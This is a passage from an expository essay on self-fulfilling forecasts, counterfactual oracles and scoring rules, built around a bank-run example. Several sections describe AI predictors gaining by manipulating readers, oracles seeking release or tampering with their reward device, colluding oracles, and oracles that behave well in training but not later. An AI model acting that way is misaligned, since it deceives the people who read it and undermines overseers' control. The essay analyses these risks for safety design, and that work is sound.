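These results assume that the learner is given the probability f(p), but a real predictor gets only one outcome at a time, either a failure or a survival. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update is still the stop-gradient update in that case. They expect convergence under suitable assumptions but do not prove it, though they point to a similar proof by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. They also warn that learning may not converge.

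Minimizing regret can also lead to self-consistent forecasts. A forecaster's regret is the score it lost by not following the best available adviser. Suppose the adviser knows which forecast the newspaper printed, and therefore the true risk, but not the outcome. After a printed forecast of 0.80 the true risk is 0.68, and an adviser who said 0.68 would have had an expected penalty of 0.2176 instead of 0.2320. The regret is therefore 0.0144 per bank. At a printed forecast of 0.60 it is zero, because the true risk is then also 0.60. Under some technical assumptions, average regret of this kind vanishes in the long run exactly when average forecast error does. This result requires grading the adviser's forecast on the outcome that followed the printed forecast. If the adviser's forecast is instead graded on the outcome it would itself have produced, the honest forecaster at 0.60 has a regret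 of 0.008 and the forecaster at 0.80 has none.

### Five ways to choose a predictor

| How the predictor or its answer is chosen | Does a forecast gain from its effect on the outcome? | Printed forecast for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning on past records without published forecasts | No | 0.45 |
| Retraining on outcomes that followed its own forecasts | No | 0.45, 0.54, 0.576, 0.590 and on towards 0.60 |
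| Reinforcement learning, with each forecast rewarded by the outcome that followed it | Yes | 0.80 |
| Choosing among models by accuracy after publication | Yes | The candidate nearest 0.80 |
| Searching at answering time for the best expected score | Yes | 0.80 |

In supervised learning on a fixed dataset, the outcomes are recorded before training begins, so the model's outputs during training cannot change them. Its later output, when a newspaper prints its answer, depends on how it generalises. If its training data covers only banks without published forecasts, it may well return 0.45. If the data includes banks with published forecasts, it could learn how outcomes respond to publication and return 0.60 when told that the newspaper will publish, but training did not select either answer for its effect.

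When a model is retrained, the new data can include the effects of earlier forecasts. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale on credit scores that create the financial distress they are supposed to indicate. A bad score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes loans harder to repay, and the next model is trained on the resulting defaults. The effect on borrowers may grow with each round of retraining. But training doesn't reward a model for having made borrowers easier to predict, because each round only compares models fitted to the same defaults.

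In reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer and receives that answer's score as its reward. Suppose newspapers in many towns print the predictor's forecasts for similar banks, and these forecasts scatter around 0.60. The slightly higher forecasts make their banks slightly more predictable and score slightly better on average, so training shifts the forecasts upwards until they centre on 0.80. The model does not need any information about depositors for this to happen. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy gradients, the family of methods that adjusts a model's answer probabilities in this way, optimise the full score, including the effect of the forecast's influence on the outcome. Q-learning also optimises the full score, because it estimates the score that each possible answer earns and picks the answer with the highest estimate.

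Whether a training method rewards influence on outcomes depends partly on the details of the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to one question. In its simplest form, it gives each answer a reward equal to its score minus the group's average. Suppose a group contains the forecasts 0.60 and 0.80 for a single bank, and the newspaper prints one of them.

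| Printed forecast | True risk | Expected penalty for 0.60 | Expected penalty for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.224 | 0.232 |

The forecast of 0.60 scores better whichever forecast the newspaper prints. Printing 0.80 makes the bank more predictable, but both forecasts benefit from that, and subtracting the average removes the shared benefit. If each forecast were printed in a different town and scored against that town's outcome, the penalties would be 0.240 for the 0.60 forecast and 0.232 for the 0.80 forecast, so training would favour 0.80. Oesterheld and colleagues mention decoupled approval, which deliberately separates influence from grading by independently sampling the action that affects the world and the action that receives the grade.

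Choosing among finished models can reintroduce the influence term after training has excluded it. Suppose a publisher tries two predictors in separate groups of towns. One returns 0.60 for banks like this one. The other returns 0.80 because of a quirk in its training, and over enough towns it has the lower average penalty, so the publisher keeps it. The same thing can happen in an automated search over training settings. If the search ranks learning algorithms by the total score they accumulate while their forecasts affect the world, it will rank an algorithm that maximises the full score above one with a stop-gradient. Krueger and colleagues pointed out this hidden route in 2020.

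Search at answering time can select outputs for their consequences even if the predictor was never rewarded for real-world outcomes. A predictor trained only on old records might correctly calculate that a printed 0.60 leads to a risk of 0.60 and a printed 0.80 to a risk of 0.68. If a designer adds a program that calculates the expected penalty for every possible answer and picks the lowest, the system returns 0.80. If the program instead adjusts the answer until it matches the predicted consequence, the system returns 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the difference as a game in which one player picks the forecast and the other picks the belief about the bank. If they move at the same time, every equilibrium is self-consistent. If the forecaster moves first, the forecaster picks the number that scores best.

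### How language models learn to forecast

Language-model forecasters of 2025 and 2026 commonly learn by reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward. According to the table above, that would be worrying if their answers could affect the outcomes. For most of them, the outcomes had already occurred, so their answers could not affect them.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on already settled questions from a prediction market (a site where people bet on events), along with news headlines relevant to each question. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) takes its questions from static monthly snapshots of the news. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search the web during training, but they used 2,100 settled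 questions and filters that hide anything published after each question's cutoff date.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of such a barrier between forecasts and outcomes. The team generated 5,120 training questions from news articles, and a separate language model used later articles to find out what had happened. That model never saw a forecast and finished its work before training started. During training, the forecaster sampled four answers to each question and was rewarded by the logarithmic score. Its Brier penalty on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Developers build these barriers to keep the outcome from leaking into the forecast, but the barriers also keep the forecast from influencing the outcome, because a prediction cannot change an election that is already over. Turtel and colleagues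 report that they are exploring feedback from deployed forecasters, which would remove this protection, but they did not test it.

Some newer systems train on events that have not happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their models 500 questions a day at 8 p.m., such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The system stored the forecasts, looked up the outcomes at 8:30 p.m. the next day, and used the Brier score as the reward. It discarded about a third of the questions because it could not find their outcomes by then. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training.

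In such a loop, the forecast comes before the event, so it could influence the reward, but only if it had some way to affect the event. Nobody reads the stored forecasts, and readers would not change the temperature in Dallas anyway. The models' web searches do reach the outside world, but they seem unlikely to change many outcomes within a day. Han and colleagues also use GRPO with four forecasts per question, all scored against the same outcome, so the comparison in the bank example suggests that much of any influence would cancel.

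*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in letting live results shape the forecaster. Its system writes questions from each day's news, learns from the outcomes the following day, and adds questions that target its weaknesses. It also turns its past searches into written advice for later forecasts. The model that evaluates those searches is not shown the outcomes, so a forecast's effect on an event could not be a reason to include it in the advice. The system ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, a public leaderboard for forecasts of events in the coming week. A leaderboard selects for live accuracy, but all entrants on FutureX forecast the same events, so a system that made an event more certain would also make it easier for its rivals to predict.

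No stop-gradient applies to written memory. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a forecaster that updates its stored lessons after each question resolves, without changing the model's parameters. If people read its forecasts, a lesson such as "for banks at moderate risk, higher forecasts have scored better" could lead it to raise a forecast from 0.60 to 0.80. A safer record would also keep the forecasts that the system considered but did not issue, so that the learner could compare all of them against the same outcome. The time-series forecaster in *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) stores its candidate forecasts before the outcome arrives and learns from them only after the forecast period ends.

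The training setup to worry about would be one where many people read the forecasts, those readers can change the events that determine the reward, and each forecast has a separate outcome. A company could build this with ordinary techniques by selling forecasts to thousands of local newspapers and training on the results.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Before language models were serious forecasters, contributors to the Alignment Forum argued about whether a pure predictor would learn to manipulate people. The usual example comes from Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", in which a company trains a machine to predict almost anything. The characters disagree about whether the machine will start producing self-fulfilling prophecies, and their disagreement is largely about what its training optimises.

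In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that a predictive system would not, by default, choose its answers to influence the world. Maxwell called a learning algorithm a dualist because it processes information about the predictor like any other data, not as information about itself, and so has no basis for selecting answers by their effects. Maxwell offered the prize for a convincing account of how such a system could still go wrong. The next post in the series was titled "Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness".

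Steven Byrnes proposed in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* that systems trained to fill in hidden parts of their data could, under certain constraints, become safe and unambitious oracles. He later worried, in *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, about training in an "interactive environment", where a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Language models of the time were not trained in one, because the order of their documents was fixed in advance. But engineers might build one on purpose, for example by asking a system for a promising solar-cell material and then training it further on articles about the material it named.

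Suppose the most likely answer is pyrite, and the articles about pyrite are hard to predict. A system that looks ahead will then find that a likely answer has a continuation that looks unlikely. It should correct this by raising the probability of those articles, since the answer will cause them to appear. Byrnes feared that a system might sometimes lower the probability of "pyrite" instead, so that its answer would depend partly on the answer's consequences. He thought this mistake could arise from habits that training rewards, such as using a guess about the wider context to predict the next word, though he didn't claim that training rewards the mistake itself.

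A commenter called interstice replied with an argument about credit assignment, which is how a training method attributes errors to outputs. If a system predicts that the European Union will pass potato laws and it passes corn laws, gradient descent makes "corn" more likely and "potato" less likely. The update does not favour an answer for making later text easier to predict. Training might still settle on a self-consistent answer, but it would be the first one it happened to reach, not the one with the lowest overall error. Another commenter agreed that a system which only learns the probability of the next word gains nothing by looking ahead, but thought that a more complicated learner might, and that the question had to be settled separately for each algorithm.

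interstice's reply is correct for gradient descent on recorded outcomes, and it makes the same point as the missing second term in the bank's gradient. It does not apply to methods that reward each answer with the score that followed it, select by live accuracy, or search over possible answers. It also does not fully answer Byrnes, because the mistake he describes happens inside the system's reasoning and needs no reward of its own. Byrnes returned to the subject two years later in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, after long discussions with Demski.

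Demski also raised an objection that applies even when credit assignment is perfect. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to follow the answer. Each prediction makes the person's behaviour a little more regular, and the machine learns the more regular pattern, so its predictions gradually become self-fulfilling without anyone intending it. The same drift occurs with the bank that has three self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If retraining starts at 0.55, the forecasts fall to 0.1, and if it starts at 0.65, they rise to 0.9. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.09 at either end, compared with 0.24 at 0.6. The bank therefore becomes much easier to predict, and perhaps much more likely to fail, although no update gave the predictor credit for the change.

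## Counterfactual oracles, which predict a world where the answer is not read

A forecast that a bank will fail can improve its own score only if depositors read it and someone later scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle that is scored only on answers nobody reads, so its best answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. They call it a counterfactual oracle because people do read most of its answers.

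### The erasure design, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle maximises its reward, at least one of its possible answers would get it released, and release brings the highest reward of all. Such an oracle gives the answer that gets it released. If the operators always switched it off before anyone read the answer, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but it would have no reason to be accurate either. Their design restores the second reason without the first. A question goes through five steps:

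1. The operators ask about a quantity F that a machine can look up later, such as whether the bank has failed by the end of the month.
2. The oracle returns an answer o, with no way of knowing whether people will read it.
3. A random device triggers an "erasure" with a small probability ε.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
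5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is the scoring rule and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. A read answer earns zero whether it is right, wrong or dangerously persuasive, so nothing that readers do can raise the reward. The expected reward is ε times the expected score after an erasure. Since nobody reads o after an erasure, F does not depend on o there, and the argument about the forecast in the sealed envelope applies again. The best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that an erasure happened.

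*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) presents the design as a coin flip between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". An ordinary oracle can increase its reward by influencing the world, because its answer affects the world and the state of the world affects its reward. In read mode, the state of the world doesn't affect the reward, while in reward mode, the answer doesn't affect the world because no one reads it.

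The argument depends on both the automatic system and the random device resisting tampering. The random device needs protection because every erasure brings a penalty under the Brier score, so an oracle would do better if erasures never happened. The reward must also cover only one question. As Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that cared about its later scores could use today's answer to bring about easier questions tomorrow, even if that answer described a counterfactual world.

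### The bank when nobody reads the forecast

Suppose the newspaper's predictor is a counterfactual oracle and erasures hide one forecast in ten. For comparison, the last column shows the penalty if the operators scored the printed forecasts instead.

| Answer | Expected penalty after an erasure | Penalty when printed | Average penalty | Expected penalty if printed forecasts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
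| 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0 | 0.0248 | 0.2565 |
| 0.60 | 0.2700 | 0 | 0.0270 | 0.2400 |
| 0.80 | 0.3700 | 0 | 0.0370 | 0.2320 |

The oracle returns 0.45 and no longer has an incentive to return 0.80. In nine months out of ten, however, the newspaper prints the 0.45, depositors react, and the true probability of failure rises to 0.54. The forecast is then nine percentage points too low for the people reading it. A forecast of 0.60 would have been correct once printed, but it would have received a worse score.

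Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in a simulated market. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the episodes in which its forecasts were erased. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not when its forecasts were published. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a forecast exactly matched the profit the company would have made without publication, publishing it made the actual profit 30 per cent higher than predicted. For the company that would have earned 6, the correct public forecast was 10.5, but training did not reward the network for giving it.

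That simulation appears to be the only published experiment with a counterfactual oracle. Nobody seems to have published an implementation in 2025 or 2026, though theoretical work has continued.

### Who needs a forecast for the unread world

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that the premise of a counterfactual question becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". For example, a counterfactual forecast of 0.45 doesn't help a depositor who wants to know whether the bank will survive this morning's headline.

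A regulator deciding whether to rescue the bank, by contrast, needs to know the risk if she does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about warnings in general, arguing that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating prophecies. For the hospital with the 70 per cent threshold, where no published forecast could be correct, a counterfactual oracle would return 90 per cent, the mortality when no forecast triggers the extra care. The hospital would then treat everyone, and mortality would fall to 20 per cent. The forecast would be 70 points too high, but it would still lead to the right decision.

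A counterfactual oracle cannot usefully answer questions about a world in which its answer is read, such as how many depositors will withdraw their money after reading its forecast, or how well its own advice will turn out. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. If doctors would try the treatment only after reading a favourable answer, the erased episodes contain no trials to learn from.

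Within those limits, the operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, provided that one erasure hides all the answers. They can also ask for the most likely value of a quantity together with its probability. With a suitable scoring rule, the oracle does best by giving the most likely value and its true probability.

### Versions without a reward, and a contrasting design

Armstrong later showed that a plain sequence predictor, which only continues a record of observations, can do the same job without a reward. The record contains past forecasts and outcomes, with a special erasure symbol e wherever nobody saw the forecast. To get a new forecast, the operators add e to the end of the record and ask for the next observation. If h is the record so far, the predictor estimates

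P(next observation | h, e).

As long as no information about a hidden forecast leaks out, this probability is the same whatever the forecast was, so the predictor does not have to search for a number that agrees with its own effects. For the bank, it returns 0.45 with the symbol. Only 0.60 would be correct without the symbol and with the newspaper about to print. The 15-point difference measures how much publication matters. In the record, the operators must put the symbol only beside forecasts that nobody read. Otherwise it would no longer indicate a world where the forecast is not read.

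In other versions, the world where nobody reads the answer exists only in the system's model. Everitt and colleagues draw a "twin network", a diagram with two copies of the world, and make the reward depend only on the copy where nobody reads the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Its users never lose an answer, but the forecast is only as accurate as the system's model of a situation that its operators do not create.

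In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer and reward the oracle for the result, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that the operators consider safe. This oracle can handle some questions that a counterfactual oracle cannot. For example, the operators can ask which research project to fund, fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, and reward the oracle for the difference in results.

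The short list limits how much harm an answer can do, but the oracle still gains from influencing the outcome. Suppose the bank's oracle may print only "fail" or "survive", depositors treat these as forecasts of 1 and 0, and the oracle earns a point for being right. If nobody read the answer, "survive" would be the better choice, with a 55 per cent chance of being right. When depositors do read it, "survive" is right 64 per cent of the time and "fail" 76 per cent, so the oracle prints "fail". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking such an oracle only "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it, which rules out the bank question.

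They also warn against splitting a long answer among several low-bandwidth oracles. Even if the operators consider any 5-bit message safe, asking two oracles for 5 bits each may produce a dangerous 10-bit message. The two oracles could collude to produce it unless the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

### How many answers to hide

A counterfactual oracle learns only from forecasts that are erased before anyone reads them. To estimate a probability near 0.45 with a standard error of five percentage points, it needs about 100 such outcomes from similar banks. That takes about 1,000 forecasts if one in ten is erased, and about 10,000 if one in a hundred is. More frequent erasures speed up learning but leave more people without an answer they asked for. Rubi and Johannes say the main drawbacks of this training include that it is expensive, slow and throws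 away information.

Medical statisticians have studied the same trade-off. When doctors successfully treat patients with high risk scores, a model retrained on the results underestimates the danger. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving no score to a random group of patients and retraining on that group alone. Its main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would get the best ordinary care, but without the score their doctors would allocate aspirin less accurately.

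They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total loss from this method grows only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A rough calculation gives the same rate. Holding out n patients causes a loss proportional to n. The typical error of the retrained score shrinks as 1/√n, so the resulting loss across the population is about N/√n. The two losses balance when n is about N^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 patients in a population of a million, or 1%, and the fraction falls as the population grows. By the same reasoning, a heavily used oracle could hide a smaller share of its answers than a rarely used one.

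Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also give a reason for preferring a prediction of the risk if the score is not read to a self-consistent score. A patient's risk might be 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment, with doctors treating in proportion to the score. A self-consistent score might then be 30 per cent. It would prompt a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30 per cent, so the score would be correct, but it would not show how much the patient needs treatment.

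They admit that withholding scores looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternative is often a less accurate score for everyone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) adds that comparing the two groups shows how the score itself affects patients. A newspaper that made the same comparison would find that banks fail 45 per cent of the time after an erasure and 54 per cent of the time after a printed 0.45. The operators can safely learn this, but rewarding the oracle for the printed cases would bring back the incentive that erasure removed.

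### When the unread world is a strange one

Erasing a forecast can itself affect how depositors behave. If the newspaper prints a forecast every month and one month leaves the space blank, depositors may suspect that the editor is hiding something. The oracle would then learn how banks fare when a missing forecast has alarmed depositors, which may be worse than 0.45. Hiding the forecasts for randomly chosen towns that are not expecting one would avoid this.

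The problem is harder when the operators never actually erase an answer and only ask the predictor to assume that nobody reads it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies this way of using language models, treating them as predictors of what would be observed under given conditions. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the condition is evidence that something odd has happened. For example, suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI has already taken control, in which case nobody would read the forecast, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that people ignore the forecast for ordinary reasons. Given that nobody reads it, the probability of a takeover rises to about 9 per cent, and the forecast will partly describe a world under hostile control.

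Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a true random number generator produces a certain result. If that result comes up one time in ten and no AI can interfere with the generator, the result carries no information about a takeover, and the probability of one stays at 1 in 10,000. If a hostile AI always rigged the generator to produce that result, the probability would rise to about 1 in 1,000. The commitment therefore helps a great deal if the predictor is confident that the generator is random, but the operators cannot guarantee that confidence just by describing the situation to it.

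### Several oracles and repeated questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking the question again after an erasure, though an editor will be tempted to. If a second oracle answers the same question and people read its answer, the first oracle's erased episodes no longer show what happens when no answer is read. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are hidden, but the first oracle learns only E(F | E₁), the expected value when its own answer is hidden.

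Rubi and Johannes expect that in practice people will ask important questions repeatedly, in different words or in parts. Related questions can also leak a hidden answer. If an erasure hides the oracle's forecast of the bank's failure but the newspaper prints its forecast of the bank's share price, depositors can infer much of the hidden forecast. Hiding all the related answers together would prevent the leak, if the operators can tell which questions are related.

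Separate organisations are harder to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where people read the other oracle's forecast but not its own.

Suppose two newspapers cover the bank, each with its own oracle, and depositors react to either newspaper's forecast as they did to the original one. If erasures are rare, the first oracle is nearly always scored in months when the second newspaper has printed its forecast b, so its best answer is f(b). If the second newspaper prints 0.45, the first oracle learns to return 0.54. Each oracle keeps adjusting to the other's forecast, and both forecasts move towards 0.60, just as a single newspaper's would if it corrected its own forecasts. With independent erasures one time in ten, they settle at about 0.577, close to the self-consistent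 forecast of 0.60, even though each oracle was designed to ignore the effects of publication.

This failure is milder than it looks because neither oracle gains by distorting its answer, as its score comes from months when its own forecast is hidden. The pair ends up near 0.60 rather than at the score-maximising 0.80. The danger is greater when several forecasts for a bank are self-consistent, since the two oracles could settle on one that leads to disaster without anyone choosing it.

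If both newspapers used the same random device, so that their forecasts always disappeared together, both oracles would return 0.45 again. But this would require rivals to cooperate, and it wouldn't prevent interaction with oracles they don't know about. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding the interaction altogether requires predicting a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. Hiding answers at random can't provide training data from such a world, and forecasts about it would be less useful because it would differ so much from the real world.

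### An answer as evidence about other answers

The two-newspaper calculation assumes that each oracle treats the other's forecast as fixed. But if the oracles are identical copies, one's answer is strong evidence of the other's. Erasing an answer stops it from affecting the world but does not remove this correlation. An oracle that took the correlation into account would reason that if it returns p, the other newspaper almost certainly prints p too. The bank's risk is then f(p) even in months when the oracle's own forecast is hidden. The expected penalty is therefore the same as for an ordinary published forecast, and the best answer is 0.80.

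Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that reasons this way "acausal". They hope training will produce the causal kind by default, since outcomes in training do not depend on which forecast the oracle makes. But an acausal oracle could behave just like a causal one throughout training and differ only later, when it had something to gain. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can control which kind of reasoning a predictor learns.

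The forecast also depends on how the operators choose their oracle. Reinforcement learning that rewards each hidden answer by its own score would push the copies towards 0.60, because random variation in one copy's answer does not change what the others print. But a publisher might instead test each model by running copies of it at every newspaper in a region, then keep the model that scores best on hidden forecasts. That would favour a model that returns 0.80, even if no oracle reasoned about its copies.

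### Another AI as the author of the predicted text

A world where nobody reads the oracle's answer can still contain other AI systems. This matters most when people ask for a document instead of a number. Hubinger and colleagues compare asking for an exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 with asking for one from 2022. The 1990 game most likely came from two brilliant human players, and the 2022 game from a computer. Similarly, if someone asks a predictor for a complete solution to a hard research problem, dated one year ahead, the most likely author may be an advanced AI. If that AI is hostile, an accurate prediction of its text could manipulate the reader, even though the predictor itself has no goal.

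Hubinger and colleagues consider several defences:

- The operators could specify a world where advanced AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But the predictor may think that a hostile AI already exists and is faking the evidence, and an improbable enough condition makes that the best explanation.
- They could ask only about the past, which lowers the starting probability of such an AI but also limits what they can learn.
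- They could accept only proofs that a machine can check. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because few useful answers take that form and people might still read them.
- They could ask for nothing beyond what people could plausibly have produced.

Restricting the oracle to low-bandwidth answers would also help protect the bank. A probability with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, which leaves almost no room for a manipulative message. It could still mislead depositors, but it could not contain an argument or a computer program. This restriction offers less protection when users want more than numbers from an oracle.

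### Which counterfactual the oracle has learned

Rubi and Johannes's title refers to a gap in the training data. Historical records contain no outcomes that the oracle's own forecasts affected, so a rule that returns 0.45 for the bank and one that returns 0.60 can fit them equally well. A third rule can fit them just as well. It assumes that a simple forecaster that always prints 0.50 has replaced the oracle, so it returns f(0.50) = 0.56. Rubi and Johannes consider this kind of replacement promising because it describes a world close to the real one and still gives a single answer.

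Real erasures narrow the choice because the hidden forecasts come from the same stream of questions as the printed ones, so an oracle that returned 0.60 would lose points whenever an erasure occurred. This works only if any question might be hidden. If the editor never allowed erasures during a financial crisis, and the oracle could recognise a crisis, its answers in a crisis would never affect its reward. Training would then not determine how it behaves in a crisis, when its forecasts affect the bank most.

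An oracle might also describe the right counterfactual world but still choose its words for their effect on the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight and chooses an answer to impress friends. An oracle would be safer if it had no information that people will see its answers, but Rubi and Johannes think this information would be difficult to remove reliably, since an oracle might infer it even from the fact that machines can make predictions.

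LawZero's researchers ask instead about a world where the answer is read. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask a predictor for the probability of an event if it were to output a given answer q. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat a published forecast as something set from outside, so that each such question has a single correct answer. This approach covers questions that a counterfactual oracle leaves out, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. For any month, we can observe only the result of the figure the newspaper printed, or of printing nothing if the month was erased.

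## Scoring competing predictors against one another

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Someone deciding how to act needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event for each action she could take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate scientists who predict global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

Suppose a regulator reads the predictor's forecasts in private. If she says nothing, the bank fails with probability 0.45. She could instead issue a public warning, hoping that the owners will put in more money. Depositors would treat the warning like a printed forecast of 0.90, so the bank would then fail with probability 0.72. These two probabilities are the correct forecasts for silence and for a warning, and the predictor's output can affect which action she takes but not either probability.

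### The forecast that nobody tests

The regulator's predictor can gain by exaggerating the danger of silence, as the intensive-care predictor did with extra care, because graders can score only the forecast for the action she takes. If the predictor is honest, she says nothing, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.2475. A predictor that reports a 0.80 probability of failure if she says nothing and 0.72 if she issues a warning leads her to issue the warning. This cuts its expected penalty to 0.2016 and makes the bank 27 percentage points more likely to fail.

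Othman and Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, a reader chooses between two actions and wants a good outcome, which follows the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The predictor earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports both numbers honestly, the reader takes the first action and the expected score is

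ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693.

If it reports 0.2 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, the reader takes the second, and the expected score rises to

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562.

They proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids the problem when a single predictor advises a reader who always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged, so it treats forecasts of survival and failure alike. No such rule can guarantee all three of these conditions together: the reader takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, the predictor does strictly best by being honest about that action, and the predictor never gains by lying about the other actions.

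In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecast for the chosen action is at least correct. Boeken and colleagues show that this forecast can also be wrong if the reader follows a different rule. Suppose she takes a hard-to-predict action whenever the forecasts are close to correct, and an easy-to-predict one otherwise. The predictor may then score best by misreporting the forecast that graders will check.

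### Subtracting the rival's score

Hudson gets round Othman and Sandholm's result by asking two or more predictors for conditional forecasts and scoring each one relative to the others. If the reader takes action a and the outcome is y, predictor i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − the average of s(pⱼ, y) over the other predictors j,

where pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for action a and s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. The scores always add up to zero.

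The reader also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the reader believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. The regulator therefore uses the lowest forecast of failure for each action. The table shows the results for two predictors, A and B, when s is the negative of the Brier penalty. Each pair gives the forecasts for silence and for a warning.

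| A's forecasts | B's forecasts | Regulator's action | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.72 | 0.45, 0.72 | Silence | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.72 | Warning | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.72 | 0.45, 0.72 | Silence | −0.1225 | +0.1225 |
| 0.45, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.30 | Warning | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.72 | Warning | −0.1764 | +0.1764 |

Getting the regulator to issue a warning reduces both predictors' expected penalties by 0.0459, because the bank's fate becomes more predictable. This doesn't improve either predictor's score relative to the other's, so neither is rewarded for steering her. Their rewards depend only on the difference between their errors about the action she takes.

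Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In an equilibrium, no predictor can raise its score by changing only its own forecasts. The theorem says that in every equilibrium, the reader takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. It is always an equilibrium for all the predictors to be honest about every action.

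The proof starts from the fact that every predictor's expected score is zero in equilibrium. A set of false forecasts therefore cannot be an equilibrium if some predictor could earn more than zero by correcting one. There are two cases:

- Someone makes an inferior action look better than the best action really is, as in the fourth row. The reader takes an action that someone has overrated. Another predictor can tell the truth about it without changing her choice, because she still believes the more favourable forecast. The honest predictor then beats the one that exaggerated.
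- Someone makes the best action look worse than it is, as in the second row. A single honest forecast is enough to get that action taken, and the predictor that supplies it beats the one that ran the action down.

A second theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule that does this must have Hudson's form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other predictors' forecasts. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, but this applies only to predictors that maximise a score they can raise through their influence.

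Relative scoring can also help with the newspaper's single printed forecast. Suppose the newspaper prints A's forecast p, and B then makes its own forecast, which stays hidden until the outcome is known. B's best forecast is the true risk f(p), so A's expected penalty relative to B is (p − f(p))², which is 0.0144 at 0.80 and zero only at 0.60. A would therefore print 0.60, which is self-consistent, whereas it would print 0.80 if scored alone.

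### How much honesty the rule secures

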